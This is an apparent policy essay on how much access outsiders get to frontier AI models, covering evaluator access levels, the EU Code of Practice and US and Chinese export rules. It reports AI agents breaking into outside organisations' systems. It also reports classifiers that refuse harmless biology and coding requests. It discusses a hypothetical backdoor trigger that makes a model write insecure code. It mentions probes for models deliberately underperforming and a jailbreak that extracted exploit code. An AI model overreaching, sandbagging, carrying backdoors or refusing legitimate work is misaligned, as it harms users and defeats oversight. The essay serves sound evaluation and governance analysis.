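Some critics think Anthropic's proposals would restrict open models without a formal ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) points out that the company has never released an open-weight model. He regards distillation as learning rather than theft, and expects restrictions on open models to lead developers worldwide to build on non-American ones. A Hindustan Times editorial, *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, argues that chip controls, mandatory tests and action against distillation favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

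David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had made a broader accusation before either the letter or Anthropic's reply, saying that the leading closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei denies this in his reply, and he didn't ask for a ban. Anthropic would still benefit commercially if its competitors had to withhold their weights. Many of the letter's signatories also have interests of their own, as the Hindustan Times editorial acknowledges. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Meta's open models undercut its closed rivals.

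In practice, the two sides could disagree most about the proposal for mandatory tests. Amodei wants the same requirement for open and closed models, but it would affect them differently. If a closed model turned out to be good at hacking, its developer could add filters, check customers' identities and release it anyway. The developer of an equally capable open model would have fewer options, and might have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. For the most capable models, a test could therefore work much like a ban on releasing weights. Supporters could reply that the unequal effect reflects a real difference in risk.

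Amodei also says that tests would have to be global to be effective. Once a developer in one country publishes a model, people everywhere can download it, and an equally capable model from another country adds little risk.

Few developers test open models the way researchers recommend. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

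Z.ai tried a compromise in August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit security flaws, and announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with few restrictions. Two weeks is long enough to find and fix some problems before release, but much shorter than the months of preparation that AISI describes.

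## Who should get deeper access, and on what terms?

A developer can let selected outsiders use more of a model than the public does while keeping the weights on its own servers. This approach, which researchers call structured access, falls between showing everyone only text and giving everyone the weights. Charnock and colleagues, who cite a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane for the idea, describe it as controlled access through interfaces that allow deeper use while guarding against misuse.

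Each account has its own permissions. A customer might receive text and a few logprobs, while an evaluator using the same servers could also request activations or fine-tune a private copy of the model.

Deciding which functions each person needs is harder. Bucknall and Trager (2023) distinguished between sampling from a model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They found little clarity about which functions would help researchers most, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Someone measuring how often a model picks a biased answer may need only logprobs, while someone testing whether its refusals survive retraining needs fine-tuning and may not need logprobs.

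### What testers miss with text alone

The best-known argument for deeper access is that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, as the title of a 2024 paper by Casper, Kolt and colleagues states. A tester who can only send prompts has to guess which ones might cause a failure, and can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs can also be wrong about what caused a reply.

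Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training so that the model writes insecure code whenever the prompt contains a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ such sequences, and a tester who sent a million prompts per second would need about 32 years to try them all. With access to gradients, the tester could measure which changes to a prompt make insecure code more likely and use them to search for the trigger, although this search can fail.

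Whether text is enough depends on what the tester wants to show. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the transcript proves that it can. But text is much weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because the tester may have missed the right prompt or the model may have performed below its ability. Before releasing a model, a company usually wants evidence of what it can't do. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which white-box methods revealed harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed. Those studies used open models, so it isn't clear how much the same methods would add for the strongest closed ones.

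### Paying developers

Developers who build products on an API mostly want a measure of confidence, which a short list of logprobs can provide for models that answer directly. They rarely need activations or gradients.

A provider knows little about most of its customers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a provider should assume that people trying to copy its model will get whatever it sells to everyone. Offering everyone a list of 20 logprobs without logit bias is fairly safe, but offering complete lists of logits is not, since they can expose the model's last layer and hidden prompts. A provider could offer more to customers whose identity it has checked, as some providers already do for sensitive capabilities.

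Evaluators have to negotiate for fine-tuning access that some customers already have. Charnock and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure has let customers fine-tune GPT-4o. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune any model that users can. That seems a reasonable minimum, since testing the original model doesn't show what a customer could turn it into.

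### Academic researchers

Academics who study a closed model may need the full distribution over tokens, its activations, or a version that won't change during the study. They are also supposed to publish their methods and data, which could include details that the developer wants to protect. Many work in groups where students share equipment and accounts.

Giving researchers the weights is much riskier than giving them an account. In February 2023, Meta distributed its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Even if each recipient is trustworthy, the risk grows with the number of copies. If 1,000 research groups each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A careless group with structured access can still lose its password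 or saved results, but it can't leak the weights because it doesn't have them.

Most existing academic programmes let researchers use a model more without giving them deeper access to it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. Six offered credits, two offered subscription seats, one offered computing time and one offered a mixture. Credits for an ordinary API don't provide logprobs if the API doesn't return them. Computing time can be more useful for research that needs deeper access, because a researcher can use it to run an open-weight model and inspect all of its internals.

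Two separate passes, each assisted by an AI model, classified the terms. Where they disagreed, the table gives both counts.

| Public terms of ten academic programmes | Number of programmes |
|---|---|
| State at least one condition for applying | 9 |
| Accept only certain types of institution | 5 |
| Don't state how long access lasts | 6 |
| Report no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Don't state who is liable | 5 or 7 |
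| Don't show a clear path from award to use without the institution's involvement | 8 or 9 |

Lavinda had expected the terms to contain many hidden requirements for universities, but each pass found only three. The bigger problem came after an award. In one case, a researcher at an American university won a workspace with 25 seats and asked the university whether students could use it with public data. The university's policy required staff to ask before acquiring even free AI tools. Its system issued a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive answer.

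That researcher was Lavinda, and one case can't show how common such delays are. The passes also agreed for only five of the ten programmes on whether an award led directly to use. Still, the four programmes that stated a duration usually gave a year, so a university that took three months to approve a project could use up a quarter of the award period. This would favour universities that already have a contract with the provider and staff who handle such requests.

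A company can provide deeper access through an academic programme, as OpenAI did with the base model code-davinci-002. A similar programme could offer full logits from a fixed version of a current model. The company would learn who wanted access and why, which it can't do with most customers.

### Three levels of access for evaluators

External evaluators test for dangerous abilities, often before a model's release, when a leak would harm the developer most. They may need access to the model without its safeguards. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

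Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for this work. The levels cover information and time as well as the model, and each includes everything in the level before it.

| | Level 1 (black-box) | Level 2 (grey-box) | Level 3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Replies and reasoning traces; a helpful-only version; the option to turn filters off | Logprobs; control over sampling; fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; the filters' responses | Full logits, activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective |
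| Information | System prompt; dangerous topics in the training data; a list of safeguards | The model's settings; how the developer ran its own tests | Full internal test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release that depends on the results |

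The paper's overview of access methods puts both logprobs and logits under grey-box access, but its list of levels includes full logits only at Level 3. Depending on which is followed, an evaluator could see values for 20 tokens or for 100,000, so a contract that promises "Level 2" should also state how many tokens the evaluator will see values for.

Deeper access isn't always more dangerous. Access to a helpful-only model counts as Level 1, because the evaluator sees only its replies, but a dishonest evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack. The logprobs of an ordinary model, at Level 2, would help much less with that. A company willing to give an evaluator a helpful-only model therefore can't easily justify withholding logprobs by citing the risk of misuse, though it might still worry about its trade secrets.

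Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide Level 2 access safely. OpenAI has previously offered outsiders fine-tuning and logprobs. Time has been harder to get, since the evaluators Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Logprobs can partly make up for a short test by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs, but they can't give the evaluator time to design a new test or fix one that fails.

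In January 2026, the same researchers wrote, based only on what companies had made public, that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Hurel and colleagues described white-box access in May without naming an evaluator that had it, and the reports on EU enforcement discussed below don't name one either. This is weak evidence that such access is still rare or absent, because a company could grant access privately. In the nearest public example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with the filters' scores and design details.

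### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The most detailed official terms are in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Companies sign the Code voluntarily as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Most relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

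Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to give the teams that test their models adequate access, including access "as appropriate" to activations, gradients, logits and reasoning traces. The teams should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. They need enough computing power, engineering support and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators, whom a signatory must normally use in addition to its own staff.

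There are two exceptions. A company can skip external testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without external evaluators if it looked for them early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

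The words "as appropriate" leave room for disagreement. A company could argue that text was enough to test for biological knowledge, while an evaluator could argue that only activations would show whether the model was deliberately underperforming. The Code doesn't settle which is right, though the Commission could challenge the company's choice. Charnock and colleagues offer their three levels as one reading of the Code, with Level 1 as the minimum.

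*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, as an earlier draft proposed. It said that companies were used to admitting selected testers under strict security and confidentiality rules, and that norms were still developing. The final terms instead require companies to give evaluators "adequate" access and tell them to consider the security risks.

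Appendix 4.3 addresses those risks for interfaces to unreleased weights. Companies must authorise only the people and software that need access, and review the list at least every six months. They must also check the interface's code for leaks and make the weights harder to extract, for instance by limiting how much data can leave.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A complete list of logits at two bytes each takes up 0.2 megabytes, so an evaluator who needs 10,000 lists a day needs a limit of 2 gigabytes a day on outgoing data. At that rate, a thief would need 500 days to extract the full terabyte of weights. But 10,000 lists are enough to work out a hidden dimension of 8,192 on the first day. The limit protects the model as a whole but not its last layer, so the company has to rely on the evaluator's promise to keep that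 layer confidential.

### Has enforcement produced more access?

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

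In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, publicly confirmed that the requests covered external evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests concerned incidents in which the two companies' AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

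So far, enforcement has publicly produced only questions to companies. None of these reports mentions an evaluator who has received logits, activations or gradients because of the new powers. That isn't surprising after only a few months, especially as the European Commission prefers to discuss compliance with companies before it uses its formal powers. If the Commission publishes the answers to its requests, they could show which evaluators the companies have used and what access those evaluators had.

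### Governments

Governments want to know whether a model threatens public safety and whether its developer has described it accurately. In the United States, CAISI has relied on voluntary agreements with developers, but the EU can demand access. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that, under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to investigate risks across the EU, or when a company hasn't provided enough information. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

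A regulation that came into force on 10 August 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, lists what the Commission can ask for: access through an API, internal access, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission must specify the technical means and a deadline, and can set minimum speeds, which would prevent a company from complying on paper with an interface too slow to use.

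These powers go further than the Code, which doesn't list weights among its examples of what evaluators may need. They also create a new risk, because a government that stored several companies' weights in one place would attract spies, and the companies would have little control over how well it protected them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission hasn't said whether weights would ever be copied there. Most tests wouldn't require this, since officials could run their own software on the company's servers.

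Legal power is of limited use without people who can apply it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office with too few specialists might get permission to study a model's activations but have nobody free to do it.

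### How RUSI rates the risks

In the RUSI report, Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk and rate how much each type of access contributes to them. Google supported the work, which drew on 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and evaluators. The next table shows three of the access types. The first covers text, logits and reasoning traces together, the second covers reading weights and activations, and the third covers changing them.

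| Risk | Queries, including logits | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone gets a working copy | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation: someone alters the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak: someone gets past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
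| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence: access continues after it should have ended | Medium | Not rated | High |

The "high" rating for jailbreaks applies to the whole category of queries, which includes the ordinary replies that every customer sees. Most of the concerns listed under it, such as studying which requests a model refuses, require only text. The matrix therefore can't show how much risk logits add beyond text, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to give them to an evaluator.

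A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the harm would be great. Jailbreaks therefore get a higher rating for queries than for reading internals, even though seeing inside a model can help an attacker plan one. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are still hypothetical. They left open models, regulators and law enforcement out of the study.

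Few of the cited incidents involve evaluators. The examples include a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and hackers who stole login tokens from a chatbot company. The LLaMA leak comes closest, but in that case Meta had given out the weights themselves. These incidents support keeping weights on the developer's servers much more than they support denying logprobs to a screened evaluator with a contract.

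### Using a model's internals without taking them away

An evaluator who needs activations usually wants to calculate something from them, and the developer can run that calculation on its own servers. Suppose an evaluator has a probe, a small classifier that estimates from activations whether a model is deliberately underperforming. For a model with 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192, the activations for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The probe reduces them to a single score. If the developer runs the probe and returns only the score, the evaluator gets the test result but learns almost nothing about the model's design.

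This protects the developer but not the evaluator, who has to reveal the probe and trust the developer to run it honestly. A developer that knows exactly how a test works could train its next model to pass it. Secure enclaves can protect both sides. An enclave is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps the data inside hidden, even from the computer's owner. The process has four steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program and on what it may output.
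2. The hardware produces a signed record of the program that it has loaded, so both can check that it is the one they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts them only inside its protected memory.
4. The program runs, and only the agreed output leaves.

The parties still need to choose the agreed output carefully, because an evaluator who received complete lists of logits could work out the hidden dimension as before. Enclaves also have practical drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues say that the parties still have to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind probably need to handle very large computations more efficiently before companies can use them reliably at scale. Every change to the test would need a new agreement, which makes open-ended exploration slow.

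Evaluators could instead work at the company's offices, in a supervised room with computers that can't send data out. They could then explore freely and change their methods as they go. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors in other industries already work with document rooms, escorts and background checks. But evaluators would have to travel, might not be able to use their own tools, and would be watched by the company they are judging. The company also couldn't stop them from remembering what they see.

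Temporary accounts are a simpler measure. If an account closes automatically at the end of a test, nobody can use it months later, when the evaluator has forgotten about it. Closing the account doesn't delete data that someone has already saved, so contracts usually need a separate rule on deleting that data.

Neither report estimates how much these measures would cost. The main burdens are the developer's staff time, computing power, and release delays while engineers set up the interface. The developer would need to do much of this work only once, since later evaluators could use the same interface. Providing logprobs alone should add very little burden, since an ordinary API can deliver them.

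Security measures can also conflict with evaluators' independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their query patterns to catch anyone copying the model. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. A developer with those records could learn the test questions and train on them. One compromise would be to log who connected, when, and how much data they downloaded, without keeping the content. This would expose someone downloading gigabytes of logits without revealing what the tests were about.

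### Who chooses the evaluators?

Under the Code, the company being tested normally appoints its own evaluators and judges whether they are qualified. It has good reasons to be selective, since an incompetent tester could leak secrets or miss a serious danger. But it can also prefer evaluators who ask for less or publish less. Demanding security requirements favour large firms, which can pay for secure offices and a compliance specialist more easily than a university group or a small charity can. RUSI's report quotes a warning by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

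The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. It suggests contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The definition doesn't mention dependence on the company for access, though this is arguably a kind of operational dependence. An organisation that exists to test leading models would have little to do if the few companies that make them stopped inviting it. Even an honest evaluator might therefore soften its wording or decide not to press for another two weeks of access.

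Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that external reviewers have no clear conflict of interest, and that stable access lets others repeat a test, so a company can't publish only its best results. The second point is convincing if the evaluator's access is stable. If the company can end that access at any time, the evaluator's independence depends on the company's goodwill.

Having a regulator appoint the testers removes much of this pressure. Experts the Commission chooses under Article 92 wouldn't need the company's approval to be invited again. They could still depend on the Commission for work, and governments have their own interests, particularly when they test foreign companies' models. It would be safer if more than one party appointed evaluators. For example, a company could choose one and a regulator another, with the same access for both.

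Companies and evaluators could also publish the terms of each test with its results, including which model version the evaluator had, whether it saw logprobs and for how many tokens, how long it had access, and who could edit the report. Readers need these details to judge how much to trust a finding. A finding of "no dangerous capability" after four days with access to text alone deserves less trust than the same finding after a month with access to activations.

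## How does restricting the interface compare with other controls?

Hiding logits limits how much each reply reveals about the model, but the user still gets the text. Someone can follow instructions for making a weapon without knowing the probability of each word. To stop that person, a provider needs controls on the content of replies or on who receives them.

The line isn't completely sharp, because logprobs can help an attacker search for inputs that get past a model's safeguards.

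### Trained refusals and classifiers

Refusals learned in post-training are part of the model's weights, so they add almost nothing to the cost of a reply. But a developer usually has to retrain the model to correct a badly judged refusal, and adjusting refusals for individual customers is hard.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks those that look harmful. Because it is separate, the provider can retrain it without changing the main model, or use a stricter version for strangers than for known customers. It protects only models that stay on the provider's servers, since people who download a model can run it without the classifier.

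Anthropic found that its first classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. In a public contest to break them, participants found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

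Even at that rate, most of the requests a classifier blocks are harmless, because dangerous requests are so rare. If 10 requests in a million were dangerous, and a classifier blocked all 10 along with 500 harmless ones, about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Safety classifiers mostly burden people in a few fields. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then help people understand symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the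 weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that someone who gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only this harmless material. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but blocks more honest users. The August update shows that a provider can narrow the margin again within two months.

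### Checking who is asking

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine developer and an attacker could send the same question, and no reader could tell them apart from the text alone.

Providers loosen restrictions for some customers after checking who they are and what they do. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is only for customers in trusted-access programmes. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on some of Anthropic's other models. A similar programme gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards.

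These checks take time and favour people with recognised employers. For example, one Anthropic plan for scientists requires a principal investigator, or equivalent, at an academic or non-profit institution. Anthropic limited even the biologists and chemists who qualified to the weaker Opus models while it set up a life-sciences programme with the US government. A provider can end a customer's special access at any time, but can't take back what the customer has already learned.

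### Two customers

Suppose two people open accounts with the same provider. One asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The other runs an online shop and wants a model to sort messages into "billing", "delivery" and "fault", with logprobs for the labels so that staff can check the doubtful ones.

Hiding logprobs does not stop the first customer, who gets the answer as ordinary text if the safeguards miss the request. A classifier can block the request or pass it to a weaker model, and the provider can close the account if the customer keeps trying. If the customer turns out to be a vaccine researcher, a trusted-access programme offers a way to get help.

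None of this applies to the shop owner, who isn't asking for anything dangerous. The provider's main reason to refuse logprobs is that the shop might be a front for a competitor. But one-word labels aren't very useful for copying a model. A million labels with 20 logprobs each would give a competitor 20 million numbers about how the model sorts shop messages, while a million ordinary replies of 500 tokens each would provide 500 million tokens of explanations, code and worked solutions. Nie and colleagues found that their student model learned maths best from text of that kind, and they conclude that hiding logits "complements but cannot replace endpoint controls".

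First-token logprobs would be enough for the shop owner, and the provider could offer them without an identity check. Withholding logprobs from everyone would deprive the shop owner of a useful tool without taking anything from the first customer.

### Watching accounts

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. It slows down anyone who needs many replies, including honest customers with large jobs, and the provider can raise it at any time. But copiers can spread their requests over many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February involved about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, an average of 667 per account. Many ordinary developers use more than that, so to detect such a campaign, a provider has to notice that the accounts are connected.

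There is some evidence that detection can slow copiers. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quoted an unnamed source as saying that safeguards against distillation had partly caused a delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that such measures work faster than limits on computing power, because they disrupt the post-training of models released between flagships.

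This evidence comes from a few anonymous sources, and Moonshot denies that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model's gains. Still, no comparable evidence shows that withholding logprobs has delayed a competitor.

Monitoring can also reveal misuse that other safeguards missed. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

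Monitoring reduces the privacy of honest customers. Anthropic's data retention rules deterred some businesses from using Fable 5, according to The Stack. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls while Anthropic's systems check it for misuse. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. A hospital or law firm no longer has to let the provider store its conversations, though the provider's software still examines them.

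### Contract terms and early access

A provider can use its terms of service to forbid customers from training a competing model on its model's replies. The provider can write these terms at little expense and change them later, but they mostly restrain people who intend to keep their word, so an honest researcher might abandon a project that a determined copier would continue.

Anthropic made a similar point when it defended a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. It said that enforcing the restriction by technical means avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", Fortune (2026) reported in June. At first, users couldn't see when the safeguard affected their results. Anthropic later apologised and made it visible, but warned that users might see more false positives.

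Providers can also release a model to selected users first. Anthropic gave a small number of partners in Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5's full abilities for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Early access gives defenders a head start and lets the provider find problems while few people have the model. Everyone else has to wait, and smaller organisations may never be selected. If the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can stop the release at any stage. If it distributes the weights, one leak can put the model in the hands of people it didn't select, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

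### Matching the control to the threat

| Threat | What hiding logits does | What acts on the threat more directly | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen parameters | Blocks the known attacks on the last layer, if users can't get around it with logit bias | Security for stored weights; limits on outgoing data | Theft of the whole model by hackers or staff |
| Copied abilities | May increase the number of replies a copier needs | Detecting linked accounts; hiding reasoning traces; contract terms | Learning from ordinary replies, including ones bought from others |
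| Exposed prompts or training data | Blocks recovery of prompts from full distributions | Keeping secrets out of prompts; training models not to copy text verbatim | Leaks through ordinary text |
| Harmful answers | Very little | Refusals; classifiers; identity checks; account monitoring | Requests the safeguards miss, and honest ones they block |
| Unmonitored use of weights | Nothing | Keeping weights private; testing models and filtering pretraining data before release | Anything people do with weights that are already public |

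Hiding logits is most useful against the first threat and one form of the third. A provider can switch logprobs off without training anything or examining anyone's requests, and can switch them back on just as quickly. Because this is so easy, providers may be tempted to hide logits where it does little good.

### The June 2026 order

Governments can restrict access too. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

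The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, the order cut off a capability that people could easily get elsewhere. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

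Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a way to rate jailbreaks so that companies and governments can respond in proportion. They propose four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion.

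Customers lost access to both models at once, with no warning. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, French president Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that such a "switch" would hurt American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. According to the article, users can download the leading Chinese models, and the US government cannot switch those off.

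### Is using a model an export?

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says that if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department cited its powers to control emerging technologies and to prevent military-intelligence uses in certain countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

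Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these powers were enough. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the technology has to be "released", which has traditionally meant handing over something like source code. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and has said that potential access to a technology isn't enough to count as a release.

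Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because users can train another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Someone can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If Commerce's argument succeeded, it would also apply to plain text, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by hiding logprobs.

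The order had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's own foreign employees, because some of them may work directly with the weights. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release. Yet Commerce relaxed this part early, on 26 June, by exempting those employees from the Mythos 5 restriction.

Export law can also apply to the content of a reply. Just Security explains that US rules cover information needed to develop or produce controlled items, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. They would therefore cover a reply containing such information whether or not the model's interface also returned logprobs. But broad rules can also obstruct defensive work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

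### What export law can do about published weights

A government can require a company to get a licence before it sends private weights abroad. Once the company publishes them, anyone can copy them, and there is no longer a single exporter to control. US export rules also have an exception for widely disseminated software.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included the one US control designed for model weights, but that control did not apply to published weights. Tech Policy Press says this is because nobody can contain weights after publication. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

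In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the moment before publication. However, a US licensing rule wouldn't stop a developer in Beijing from publishing a model that Americans could download. Another article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open-weight models but says their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as should developers of closed models.

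Restricting access to computing power can affect foreign developers. The November rule restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

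A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing. That would delay future open models without affecting any that people have already downloaded. The rule is an imprecise way to control open models because it also restricts Chinese companies that never publish weights.

The United States has been more cautious about acting against the developers themselves. As of mid-October, it hadn't added Chinese open-weight companies to its export blacklist, the Entity List, over the distillation allegations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

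### China's draft rules

In October 2026, China proposed rules that take nearly the opposite approach to the June order. They would control the transfer of a model's weights and other core technology abroad but not foreigners' use of a model on its developer's servers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need to meet only one of three conditions to fall under the main item on large models:

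- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on one of several measures, such as overall performance or number of uses.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs reached about a fifth of it. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is vague because ranking organisations often disagree and the draft doesn't name one.

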